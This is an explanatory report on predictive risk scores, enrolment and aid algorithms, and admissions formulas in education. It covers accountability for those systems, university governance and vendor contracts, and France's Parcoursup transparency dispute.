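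Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about the students and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. They tested both models on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11 percent, or about 4,400, whom each rated most at risk. Of the students the full model picked, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those the school-level model picked.

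The full model therefore identified about 300 more students who wouldn't graduate. But if help raised each student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group would produce about 220 extra graduates, because neither group is close to certain to graduate anyway. This assumes the help works equally well for both groups. The students picked by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better, but that is a guess. The school-level model also misses struggling students at good schools.

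Targeting schools has the advantage of pointing to different remedies, such as smaller classes at the five schools that account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their result to places such as New York City, whose social and geographic make-up may be very different from Wisconsin's. The result also doesn't transfer directly to a university, where all the students attend the same institution. The nearest equivalent would be to find and improve first-year courses that unusually many students fail.

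Some newer models also rely mostly on students' circumstances. In *AI-Driven Early Warning Systems for Student Success* (2025), fixed demographic features accounted for 68 percent of the influence on the predictions, and students' engagement over time for just over 1 percent. The paper presents this as an advantage because it allows predictions in the second week of a course. But a score that depends mainly on a student's background gives an adviser little to discuss with the student, who can do almost nothing to change the score.

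### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the result. Admitting applicants according to their predicted first-year grades is one example. The term doesn't cover admitting everyone above a fixed test score, or using a model that imitates admissions officers' past choices, since such a model doesn't predict a future outcome.

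From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE in PhD admissions. GRADE was trained on past admissions decisions and estimated how likely the committee was to accept each applicant, so that reviewers could spend most of their time on borderline files. Its developers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, reported that it cut reviewing time by at least 74 percent. Critics objected that a model trained on past admissions would repeat the committee's old preferences, but the department said it dropped GRADE in 2020 because it had become too difficult to maintain.

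Risk scores do fit the definition if universities base decisions on them, and EAB's Navigate is one of the paper's eight case studies. Besides unequal errors and the gap between predicting and helping, Wang and colleagues list five recurring flaws:

- The target may not be what the university cares about. Some Navigate customers predict whether a student will enrol next autumn, which says little about whether the student is learning.
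- The people a model scores may differ from those in its training data.
- Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.
- A proper way to contest decisions takes staff time, which reduces the savings that justified the system.
- People adapt to a measure. Students who learn that easy courses lower their risk score may choose them for that reason.

Wang and colleagues conclude that systems that base decisions on predictions about people are illegitimate unless the developer or user can justify them, and that critics should not have to prove harm. The argument is weaker when a score is just one of several things a person considers. Much of the evidence on Navigate was also partial or circumstantial, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to companies' lack of transparency.

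The main reply is that human judgement is also inconsistent and biased. Wang and colleagues accept this and add that it is costly and often lacks a stated goal. The UK grant reviewers in Yusuf's study barely agreed with one another, and in Kentucky judges' discretion led to harsher treatment of Black defendants. A model at least has a defined target, and researchers can count its errors by running it again on thousands of past students. Gándara and colleagues could measure the gaps between groups and test ways to narrow them only because they were studying models, and few committees could be examined so thoroughly.

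But a university has more options than a model or a committee. Wang and colleagues point to simple formulas that staff can work out by hand, which are often about as accurate as machine learning, and to rules based on broad categories. They also suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. A university that uses a lottery openly admits that nobody can tell which of two good applicants will do better. France, by contrast, replaced its lottery for oversubscribed degrees with committees in 2018.

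The reply therefore refutes the claim that a flawed model must be worse than what it replaces, but it doesn't show that the model is better. According to *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), a risk predictor's value depends on its effect on welfare outcomes, such as graduation rates, compared with the institution's alternatives. A university could, for example, spend the software budget on another adviser instead.

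### Offering help, refusing a place and setting aid

A wrong prediction can help or harm a student, depending on what the university does with it. If the university gives extra support to students predicted to fail, the errors that Gándara and colleagues found would direct more support to Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated anyway. Students wrongly predicted to succeed would miss out on that support, including about two-thirds of the white students and nearly three-quarters of the Asian students who never finished.

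Offers of help can also do harm. *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (The Markup, 2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former student in Wisconsin, who said of the high-risk label that "you're not even giving them a chance". The harm also matters legally if race is one of the inputs. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) reports US civil rights lawyers' argument that a public body's use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts seems to be such an interest, but the justification is weak if the label stigmatises students and doesn't help them graduate. A modestly accurate score may still be good enough for offering support if the help works, is free and is open to students who aren't flagged.

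Refusing a place needs much stronger grounds. If the model wrongly predicts failure, the applicant loses a place, and in the data above this error was more common for Black and Hispanic students. The university never discovers the mistake, because the rejected applicant never studies there. Gándara and colleagues report that other researchers have advised against using such models for admission. Wang and colleagues treat admission as an opportunity, and denying an opportunity needs less justification than imposing a burden such as detention before trial. Most applicants can also try several universities, though that argument is weaker for someone who can afford to attend only the local one.

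In financial aid, even an accurate prediction can work against the student. Alex Engler's Brookings analysis, *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, describes how a model first estimates how likely each admitted applicant is to enrol if offered different scholarship amounts. An algorithm or staff then compare ways of dividing the money and choose the one that best meets the college's goals, such as filling places or raising revenue.

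Suppose tuition is $30,000 and a college can offer each of two applicants $5,000 or $10,000.

| Applicant | Chance of enrolling with $5,000 | Chance of enrolling with $10,000 | Expected tuition with $5,000 | Expected tuition with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 40% | 45% | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Noah | 20% | 40% | $5,000 | $8,000 |

A college trying to maximize revenue offers Mia $5,000 and Noah $10,000. The calculation leaves out financial need. Mia's decision may hardly depend on the offer because this is the only college she can reach from home. If applicants from one racial group tend to have fewer alternatives, they could systematically get smaller offers, even if the model never uses race.

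There is some evidence that these systems do what colleges want. At one large public university, an optimisation algorithm raised the share of admitted out-of-state applicants who enrolled from 12.1 to 14.8 percent, partly through a new, lower tier of scholarships. Vendors advertise that they find the "minimum amount of aid necessary" to meet a college's goals. The harm to students is less certain. Brookings cites a study in which an extra $1,000 of merit aid raised a student's odds of graduating by around 0.9 percent, and need-based aid had a much larger effect. Smaller awards could therefore lead more students to drop out, though the data needed to confirm this aren't public. Some students may also have switched to a college that made them a better offer.

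The analysis predates the EU's AI Act, and newer figures are hard to compare with it. Brookings estimated that at least 700 US institutions bought enrolment algorithms, and cited a 2015 survey in which over 75 percent of colleges used analytics to manage enrolment. In the College Board's 2025 survey, only 13 percent reported using AI for statistical enrolment analytics. The practice probably hasn't shrunk that much. Vendors most often use logistic regression, a decades-old statistical technique that many colleges may not consider AI. The GAO inquiry that Walberg requested would cover scholarships, so it could provide better evidence.

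Brookings recommends that colleges base admissions only on merit and need-based aid only on financial need, without using predictions of whether a student will enrol. For other scholarships, it suggests that colleges estimate how each way of dividing the money would affect graduation. Colleges could also have people decide a random sample of awards without the algorithm and compare the results with the algorithm's.

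## Who answers for a decision shaped by a score

A college that uses a poor prediction to allocate scholarships or advisers' time owes an explanation, but it is often unclear who must give it and who can demand it.

### What accountability means

People use the word "accountability" for almost any kind of good conduct. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor, whose conduct is in question, and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a manager. The relationship counts as accountability only if:

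- the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum
- the forum can ask questions and pass judgement
- the actor may face consequences

The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often can't impose a penalty but can still get redress for the person who complained.

Responsibility is a duty to do something, such as testing a model every year, and a person can have that duty without having to explain to anyone how they carried it out. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, which is only one of the consequences someone might face. Transparency means that information is available. Virginia Tech has published FAQs about its AI essay reader, but they don't give an applicant who finds them unconvincing a way to make anyone answer questions.

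Bovens counts the media as an informal accountability forum. Texas A&M removed risk scores from advisers' screens after The Markup reported that the scores used race, although the university had no duty to justify itself to a news organisation.

### How discretion moves to designers

The official a student deals with may have had little influence on the outcome. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how this happened in the Dutch student grant system.

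1. Until the mid-1960s, officials judged who was gifted and poor enough for a grant and how much to pay. They had wide discretion, meaning freedom to choose between outcomes. They could, for example, give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.
2. Computers then began to store records and print decisions. Automatic printing required standard types of decision, which required a standard way of assessing students, which in turn required standard information about them.
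3. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision and officials could do little except accept or reject it. They were still formally responsible, but in practice they pressed a button to accept.
4. From 1986, a new law set out the assessment in detail. Staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

Discretion had moved to the people who turned the law into software. They had to settle what vague terms meant, and each choice applied to every student. An administrative court, for example, rejected their version of the rules on travel expenses. But fixed rules left officials much less room to act on their prejudices.

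The Dutch court could compare the software with a law, but a court reviewing a risk score has much less to check, because no law sets how much weight a model should give to a student's age or school grades. The designers of a risk score therefore have more freedom than the Dutch programmers had. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that apply legal rules to thousands of cases. University advising fits that description only partly, because advisers can still choose what to say to students, although the system often determines which students they meet.

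### A student whom nobody contacted

For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) spent four months in 2023 studying a public college in Ontario. They interviewed 33 people, from students to vice presidents, about how the college used data. McConvey worked there full-time, which probably made access easier but also made the researcher less independent. The college's early-alert system rates each student red, yellow or green according to their predicted chance of finishing, and advisers see the colour but not the probability.

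*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary student based on that fieldwork and on later analysis of the college's records. He is a first-semester international student struggling with courses taught in his third language. Most earlier international students finished, so the model rates him as likely to succeed. He appears on no adviser's list, and his adviser first learns of him when he fails to register for the winter term.

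Suppose he asks why nobody contacted him. Five people or bodies contributed, and each has a plausible defence.

| Who | What they contributed | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Supplied the platform that built the model | The college chose the data and what to predict |
| Analyst | Loaded the records and accepted the model that the platform recommended | The platform hid most of the details |
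| Head of enrolment or student services | Commissioned the system and decided what each colour should trigger | The data team was responsible for accuracy |
| Adviser | Contacted the students on the list | He wasn't on it |
| Governing board | Pressed managers to use evidence and approved the budget | Nobody told the board about missed students |

The Ontario interviews suggest that such defences can be sincere. The analyst who built the models used DataRobot, a commercial platform that selects and trains models automatically, and didn't know why the college had chosen it. The analyst alone judged whether a model was accurate enough, and wouldn't give McConvey and Guha the accuracy figure, but said that it was more than half and that a model below 60 percent would be unusable. The director whose team had commissioned the system said "we own the project, but they own the mathematics". The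 director trusted the data team to check for bias, but that team had no process for this beyond what the platform did automatically.

This is known as the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

- Corporate: the organisation answers as a single body.
- Hierarchical: the person at the top answers to outsiders and then questions the people below.
- Collective: any member can have to answer for the whole organisation.
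- Individual: each person answers for their own contribution.

The corporate approach is best for the student, who then doesn't have to find out who did what. But the college could apologise to him and change nothing. The individual approach assigns blame most fairly, but it requires records of who made each choice. A collective approach could punish the adviser for a model they had never seen. The college as a whole could instead answer to the student, then have a senior manager work out internally what went wrong. This works only if the manager can get answers from the vendor.

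Some of the choices that caused the error may look like mathematics. The Ontario college classed the quarter of students with the lowest predicted chances as at risk. If 300 students in a year group of 1,000 are going to leave, even a perfect model would miss at least 50 of them, because only 250 can be flagged. Whoever chose to flag a quarter of the students has to answer for those 50.

### Why blame falls on the nearest person

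*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes but had kept the reactor running. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the focus on them drew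 attention away from designers, managers and regulators.

An adviser who doesn't act on an alert is in a similar position, because the records show a warning and no phone call. They may not show that the adviser had 400 students or that most of that week's alerts were false alarms. The adviser has a much better defence if the system never flagged the student, but people may then blame the student for not asking for help.

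An article in Times Higher Education suggests a rule that educators keep responsibility for all AI outputs they share with students, along with a promise that the university will support staff who follow approved guidance. Without that promise, a lecturer could take all the blame for errors in software that someone else chose.

### What a university owes a student it has flagged

Smith (2026), in *AI has moved into universities' engine room*, asks who is at fault when a system flags a student as at risk and nobody contacts the student. The answer depends on whether the university had a duty to act.

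One argument for such a duty rests on the university's power over its students. Prinsloo and Slade (2016), in *Student Vulnerability, Agency and Learning Analytics*, warn that some uses of student data ignore universities' fiduciary duty, the duty of a more powerful party to act in the interests of someone who depends on it. Another argument rests on the university's stated reason for collecting the data. Sheffield Hallam University's *Institutional Learning Analytics Code of Practice* (2023) justifies processing students' data by the university's legitimate interest in supporting them. That justification is much weaker if a university collects the data and then ignores the warnings drawn from it.

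Jisc provides digital services to UK colleges and universities, and its *Code of practice for learning analytics* warns them that they may have a legal obligation to intervene when data reveal that a student is at risk. The code tells them to specify when they will intervene and who will do it, and to keep auditable records. It doesn't say how high the risk must be to create the obligation.

A strict duty to help every flagged student would take a lot of staff time. At Georgia State, ten minutes on each alert would add up to almost 17,000 hours a year. A higher threshold would reduce the workload but leave more students without help. Many flags are false alarms, and some students don't want a call. Under Jisc's code, universities should normally ask for consent before a personal intervention.

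A more realistic duty would be to consider each flag within a set time and either contact the student or record a reason for not doing so. If things later went wrong, the student would at least have a decision to question. But this wouldn't help a student who was never flagged, so every student also needs a way to get help that doesn't depend on a score.

### Inventories and approval committees

A university can't oversee a system it doesn't know it has. Smith argues that most universities couldn't produce a single list of their significant uses of AI and automated decision-making. The article is an opinion piece and cites no survey, but the Ontario interviews are consistent with the claim. One staff member whom the college regarded as a "data person" didn't know everything it collected or how it used the data.

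Some universities now require lists of AI systems. Texas State University System's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires each institution to appoint an AI Risk Officer, who must develop a process to find and record all "heightened scrutiny" AI systems. A list limited to AI could miss simple formulas and rule-based alerts, as surveys and laws about AI could. Smith's proposed list avoids this by including any significant automation, and it also records the decisions each system shapes and the group responsible for it.

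Approval committees differ in who sits on them and what they approve. Northeastern University's *New AI Policy* sends certain uses to a committee of experts from the faculty, the provost's office, IT, the legal office and human resources. It doesn't list advisers or students among these groups, though they are the most likely to know what happens after an alert. At Victoria University in Australia, a steering committee approves AI policies and major projects, and reports through the vice-chancellor's group. A sub-committee oversees ethical and legal risks. Stanford University's *Governance Framework* also calls for defined roles, but describes itself as "not a policy or a mandate", so staff could presumably ignore it without breaking a rule.

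In New Zealand, the University of Otago's *AI Governance Policy* requires a risk assessment before anyone uses an AI system on confidential or restricted information. This would probably cover most risk scores, because they use student records. But the requirement depends on how sensitive the data is, not on how the score affects the student, and a system that keeps records secure can still produce flawed scores.

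### What vendor contracts allow

According to McConvey and colleagues, contracts generally let a university control the data it sends and what it does with the scores, but not inspect or change the model. Even if a contract includes a right to audit, the vendor may offer little cooperation and the university may lack the expertise to carry out the audit. Universities can also acquire cheap subscriptions, donated software and new features in existing products without the usual purchasing review.

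McConvey and colleagues tested how much a college can achieve from this position. They built a replica of the Ontario college's model using records from 168,550 students, then tried six ways of making its results fairer without changing the model. None consistently reduced the gaps between groups. Two of the methods, as the researchers set them up, treated smaller groups as disadvantaged, which was sometimes wrong. International students, for example, were a smaller group than domestic students but already had the highest predicted success rates. Raising those predictions further would take even more struggling international students off advisers' lists.

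The researchers call the result fairness theatre, meaning that the figures on a college's dashboard look more equal while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse. The exact error rates may not apply to the live system, because the researchers couldn't compare their replica with it. But any college that can adjust only the final scores faces the same basic limits.

Secrecy can also leave a public body unable to defend its decisions. *Algorithmic decisions in education governance* (Wang, 2024) describes how Houston's school district rated teachers with a company's proprietary software. Teachers sued, arguing that they couldn't understand or challenge the ratings, and the district agreed in a settlement to end its contract with the company.

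A university that expects to answer questions from students needs to secure the means of answering them before it signs.

| Question | What the contract would need to include |
|---|---|
| Why did this student get a low risk score? | Stored scores, with the data and model version behind each one |
| Does the model miss some groups more often? | A right to test it on the university's own students and publish the results |
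| Did an update change the scores? | Advance notice, and a chance to compare the old and new versions |
| What else does the vendor do with students' data? | Limits on reuse, and a way to check that the vendor keeps to them |

A single college has little power to demand such terms, but a group of universities that buy together might have more. The State University of New York adopted systemwide AI rules in 2026, with safeguards for data privacy and high-risk uses, according to the University at Buffalo's *SUNY sets systemwide AI policy* (2026). A system that size could also negotiate one set of contract terms for all its campuses.

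### Fresh approval after an update

A university's approval of a tool can go out of date when the vendor changes the software. Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University gives a hypothetical example in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026). A university approves a tool to draft feedback for lecturers, and an update then lets it propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still has to click "Confirm", but the software has already suggested the grade and the reasons for it.

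At the University of Sydney, this update would make a permitted tool prohibited. According to Poudyal, the university allows approved AI feedback but prohibits AI-generated marks for work that counts towards a student's result.

Poudyal proposes a new review when:

- a tool moves from giving feedback to grading
- its role in misconduct decisions changes
- human intervention moves to a later point in an assessment

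Academic officials with authority over assessment would decide whether the old approval still holds. Technical and purchasing staff would supply most of the evidence, and students could help identify possible harms. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a university that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider.

Poudyal's triggers concern assessment, but they would be just as useful in advising. For example, EAB's addition of autonomous functions to Navigate360 should lead to a new review.

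The triggers would miss an update that changes a tool's results but not its purpose. For example, an automated essay marker can start giving lower marks after its vendor updates the model. The Ontario college updates its risk scores every semester, and a committee that had to reapprove every change would soon stop reading the paperwork. A university could instead run the old and new versions on the same past cases and ask the committee to review the update only if more than, say, 5 percent of students changed category. It would also need to check each group of students separately, because some harmful changes affect only a small group.

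### Policies that name an owner

Smith wants governing bodies to insist on knowing who owns each system, who can change its settings and what students and staff can do if it seems wrong. Several universities have answered the first question, but fewer have dealt with the other two.

Sheffield Hallam's code makes the Dean of Students responsible for learning analytics overall and the Head of Applications responsible for collecting the data. Three post-holders share responsibility for interventions. Students can see their own data and ask their adviser to show them what staff see. But the code doesn't require anyone to contact a student whose data suggest a problem, and it provides no way to appeal against how staff used the analytics. Its contract terms for outside companies cover security and data protection but not accuracy audits, and it doesn't require fresh approval after an update. The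 code also says the university won't use learning analytics for profiling, but the system produces an engagement indicator that staff can use to decide whom to contact, which could well be profiling under the GDPR's broad definition.

The University of Otago's *Staff Use of AI Systems Policy and Procedures* requires an accountable "AI System Owner" for each approved system. This is more precise than making one dean responsible for every system, because a student's complaint can go to someone who knows the software. But the requirement doesn't identify a body to which the owner must answer. An owner who answers only to the office that bought the system is unlikely to face difficult questions about whether the purchase was justified.

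At Lander University in South Carolina, the Board of Trustees is the policy owner of *AI Governance and Responsible Use* (2026). The policy has sections on purchasing, pilot projects and violations, but none on appeals by students. A board can end a contract, but it is too far from daily work to notice that one student never got a call.

Universities can avoid these gaps. The stated aims of United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* include vendor review, monitoring, and complaint and appeal protections for AI that has a high impact on students.

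### Questions from Congress

Outside bodies can ask vendors questions that a single customer can't. On October 1, 2025, the House and Senate Judiciary Committees (2025) wrote to EAB's chief executive as part of an inquiry into whether enrolment software helps colleges coordinate their prices, financial aid and admissions.

The legal theory is that competitors can collude without speaking to each other. If two colleges each give a vendor their unpublished scholarship offers, and the vendor uses both sets to advise each college how little it can offer, the effect could be the same as if the colleges had agreed on prices. The letter argues that this may violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements.

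The committees asked for a list of EAB's products for undergraduate institutions by October 15, and for four things about each one:

- how it works and what it can recommend
- whether it uses algorithms for recruitment, enrolment, pricing, aid or admissions, who creates them and what data train them
- whether it uses applicants' data, such as family income, for those purposes
- which institutions use it

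The request for customers' names could be especially useful, because students often don't know that their college uses such software. The letter includes no questions about how often the products are wrong, or what happens to students when they are. Its questions are addressed to the vendor, whereas the GAO inquiry that Walberg requested would examine how colleges use AI. In Bovens's terms, Congress is a forum with power over EAB, since it can change the law. But it is looking into competition, so a student whom nobody called would get little from its questions.

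### Faculty control or central control

The case for faculty control rests on academic judgement, meaning decisions that depend on scholarly expertise. Deciding whether an essay deserves a high mark, or whether a weak start in chemistry predicts failure, takes knowledge of the subject that a purchasing office doesn't have. Faculty also see students every week and traditionally noticed who was struggling. In Ontario, they provided the grades that trained some of the models but had no part in designing the alert system. A professor who had worked full-time at the college since 2014 could only guess which data systems it used.

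McConvey and Guha argue that this shifted power to the college's business division, which includes the data office. A vice president said the college was responsible for "turning a profit" to reinvest in growth. An office with that aim might reasonably build an alert system to protect tuition income, but a student may be better off transferring.

The case for central control is that somebody has to see the whole institution. A department can't negotiate with a large vendor, keep a full inventory or test whether a model treats students in different faculties alike. At the Ontario college, enrolment projections from different offices sometimes conflicted, and one school built its own dashboard because it couldn't get the data it needed. Students also need the university as a whole to answer to them, which is difficult if every department has its own rules.

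Faculty control doesn't guarantee good systems. An academic department at the University of Texas at Austin ran GRADE, a PhD admissions model, and the model still drew criticism. Faculty committees may also meet too rarely to keep up with software updates, and many advisers who use risk scores aren't faculty.

Faculty are better placed to decide whether a score is an acceptable reason to refuse a place or change a mark, while a central office is better placed to run the inventory, negotiate contracts and test updates. Smith proposes a joint group of academics, professional staff, students and specialists in IT, data protection and equality. Such a group could settle disputes between faculty and the central office, but it would involve more people, so each system would still need one named person who has to appear and explain it. Neither that person nor the head of the office that bought the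 system can chair the body that judges the explanation.

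## What students are told about the system and the reasons

A university can explain a scoring system fully to its auditors and still tell students nothing they can use. Students who have lost a place or had an unexpected call from an adviser usually want to know why, but universities often give them other information instead.

### Four kinds of disclosure

| Kind | Example | What the student still doesn't know |
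|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We use software to help score essays" | What the software looks for, and whether it mattered |
| Criteria | "We consider maths, physics and French, and maths counts most" | How the university turns the grades into a ranking |
| How the model works | The formula, or the training data, target and error rates | What happened in their own case |
| Reasons for one outcome | "Your weighted average was 0.2 points below that of the last person admitted" | Whether the rule is a good one, and whether it treats some groups worse |

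These kinds of disclosure help different people. Students who receive notice know there is something to ask about. Criteria are most useful before anyone applies. Information about the model mainly helps outsiders with the skill to test it, such as researchers, journalists and student unions, while reasons help the person who wants to contest a result. Virginia Tech's FAQs give notice of its AI essay reader and explain part of how the system works, namely the two-point rule for a second reading. The public registers of algorithms that some governments keep similarly combine notice with information about how systems work.

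A university can't make up for one missing kind of information by giving more of another. Publishing the entire source code may not help a rejected applicant understand why they were turned down, and giving every applicant a clear reason may not reveal that the formula penalises a whole region.

### A correct answer that isn't a reason

Suppose an applicant, Lina, applies for a course with 100 places. The university ranks applicants by a weighted average of grades out of 20, with maths counting for 50 percent, physics for 30 and French for 20. Lina's grades are 15, 13 and 12, so her average is 13.8. The university rejects her, and when she asks why, it tells her the three grades and their weights.

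The explanation is true, and parts of it are useful because Lina can redo the sum and would spot a mistyped grade, but it doesn't tell her why 13.8 wasn't enough. Dong, Garg and Dean, in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, point out that because places are limited, the decision on one applicant depends on the others. If the last person admitted had 14.0 this year and 13.6 last year, Lina's record would have got her in last year. A better answer would give her the cut-off and tell her that half a point more in maths would have been enough.

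Even that answer explains the result but does not justify the rule. Lina might ask why physics counts for more than French, and the university would need evidence that physics matters more on this course.

The gap is wider if the university uses a model trained on its past decisions. The university might accurately tell Lina that her school, choice of courses and lack of activities lowered her score. But they lowered it only because the office had seldom admitted applicants like her. Nobody would consider "we've rarely taken people like you" a good reason if an admissions officer gave it.

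Chance may also be part of the true explanation. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) reports that when researchers retrained a ranking model on random samples of the same past applications, at most 9 percent of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20 percent. So more than half of the applicants in any one version's top fifth would have missed the top fifth in at least one other version. Lina could not learn from a list of inputs, however accurate, that a slightly different sample might have put her above the cutoff.

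Risk scores that depend mostly on a student's background raise the same problem. A message such as "You have missed two assignments" is much cruder than a risk score, but it gives the student something to correct or change.

### The French students' union and the local formulas

The longest public dispute over these kinds of disclosure concerns Parcoursup, the French platform that replaced APB in 2018. The ministry published the platform's national algorithm that May. But this algorithm mostly sends out offers in the order each programme's committee has set, so it can't show why one applicant ranked above another.

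The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes a ministry spreadsheet that many committees use to produce a first ranking. The committee chooses a coefficient for each grade, decides how to count the school's written assessments, and must add its own mark after looking at the applicant's file. It can raise a mark by hand if it leaves a comment. Half the programmes used this tool in 2019, and the others were free to use different software or none.

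The committee that oversees Parcoursup objected to calling such spreadsheets "local algorithms". The objection is reasonable on technical grounds, but an applicant can lose a place because of a weighted sum just as they can because of a neural network, and the formula is far easier to publish.

French law normally gives a person the right to ask about any algorithm behind an official decision on their case. The authority must then tell them:

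- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed, and where they came from
- the parameters and any weights, as applied to that person
- the operations it carried out

The 2018 law on student admissions made an exception for the local formulas. To protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations, it required universities only to tell applicants that they could ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for the decision. The Senate voted to delete the exception a few weeks later, but the National Assembly restored it.

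The National Union of Students of France (UNEF) asked the University of the Antilles for its ranking procedures and source code. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand them over, reasoning that the exception restricted applicants but not third parties such as a union. In June 2019 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling. It held that only applicants could request this information, and only about their own applications, though a university could choose to publish more.

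UNEF had also asked the universities of Réunion and Corsica, and both had refused. In those cases it challenged the exception itself. UNEF argued that secret formulas violated Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account. It also argued that rejected applicants couldn't contest a refusal in court without knowing how the university had ranked them.

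The Constitutional Council recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*. Lawmakers may limit this right for a good enough reason if the limits are proportionate. The Council accepted secrecy as such a reason because lawmakers had regarded the choice of criteria as inseparable from the judgement of each application. It also found several safeguards. A committee has to assess the applications itself, applicants can see the general criteria before they apply, and a refused applicant can ask how the committee weighted those criteria.

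But the Council held that permanently excluding everyone else went too far. Every institution must therefore publish the criteria it used after each admissions round and state how far it used algorithms. The Council rejected the argument about court challenges because a refused applicant can still sue.

The union lost its challenge to the exception but secured a duty to publish. It didn't get the formulas and code it had first asked for.

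### What the reports show

A February 2021 decree made the ruling's requirement a standing obligation. In its 2023 answer to Latombe's parliamentary question, *Problèmes de transparence de Parcoursup*, the ministry put the number of reports at more than 11,000 a year. Each report contains a written account of the past round and a table of the criteria.

Not every programme supplies the required report. The *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) of the oversight committee, the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master, found that 73 percent had done so in the 2025 round. Another 15 percent had not, because they were new to the platform or offered apprenticeships without examining applications. The remaining 12 percent had no such explanation. If that share holds for all 25,827 programmes listed in 2025, about 3,100 reports were missing without explanation.

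The reports and the figures on the platform together give applicants a fair idea of who gets in. One sought-after law degree regularly made offers to applicants with averages above 14 and rarely to those with 12. In one preparatory class for maths and physics, nine in ten of those admitted had averages between 16 and 20.

However, a profile of last year's successful applicants doesn't reveal the rules used to select them. The oversight committee found that selective programmes don't disclose the simple criteria they use to reject applicants, although the ministry's instructions expressly require it. The committee has made recommendations on this for eight years. Lina might learn from a report that most of those admitted had at least 14, but not that the programme set aside every file with less than 10 in physics. An applicant below such a threshold would waste one of a limited number of choices.

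Two members of parliament, Courbon and Gumbs (2026), reached a harsher view in *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*. They found that committees generally use local algorithms, partly to preselect applicants, and that the committees' methods often go beyond the criteria on the platform. If so, some of the published criteria are incomplete as well as vague. Courbon and Gumbs recommend publishing the formulas, stating when in the process committees use them, and displaying any criterion that eliminates an applicant outright. A 2023 Senate report had already called the ranking methods "too opaque" and asked for each subject's coefficient to be made public, according to Le Figaro's *Parcoursup, un rapport du Sénat dénonce une procédure trop opaque* (2023). Since 2023, programmes have shown the weight of each broad criterion, which is less than the Senate wanted but more than most universities elsewhere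 offer.

The timing also limits what a rejected applicant can do with a report. Results start to arrive in early June, and a rejected applicant has one month to request reasons. But instructions from the Académie de Lille (2025), a regional education authority, gave programmes until October 13 to enter their reports. Each report is therefore mainly useful to the next year's applicants.

The 11,000 reports improve the second kind of disclosure, criteria. They contain little of the third kind and aren't meant to supply the fourth. Outsiders who want to know how a ranking formula works still have to examine formulas a few at a time, as *Sélectionner pour mieux régner* (2025) did with three.

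### The universities' case for secrecy

The association of French university presidents, the Conférence des présidents d'université, welcomed the 2020 ruling in *La décision du Conseil constitutionnel stabilise juridiquement Parcoursup* (2020). It said that the ruling protected the independence of teaching staff, and that universities had always given reasons to applicants who asked for them. It accepted the new reports as an addition that did not change how universities worked.

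Their best argument is probably that committees need room for judgement. A committee may not know how much weight a teacher's comment deserves until it has read some files. If it had to defend every coefficient in public, it might adopt a rigid formula that was easy to defend but worse at choosing students.

Catherine Moisan, a member of the oversight committee, said that some practices, such as favouring girls in certain fields, could carry a legal risk even if they were virtuous. News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024) reports this along with the oversight committee's proposal to help committees explain their quantitative criteria openly and without risk. That seems the right approach, because a university can defend a practice if it is lawful, and applicants have an interest in finding out if it isn't.

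The Defender of Rights, who handles complaints against French public bodies, answered the point about secrecy by saying that publishing the criteria and how a committee applies them doesn't reveal what it thought of any particular applicant. The Court of Auditors added that these committees are hard to compare to exam juries, because the head of the institution takes the final decision, and that their first sorting was increasingly automated. The Defender's distinction is convincing. It would let a committee keep its discussion of Lina private while publishing the coefficients it applied to everybody. It is less helpful where a committee has no fixed coefficients, but the committee could say so.

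### A right to an explanation in EU law

The GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear for years how much information this required, until the Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

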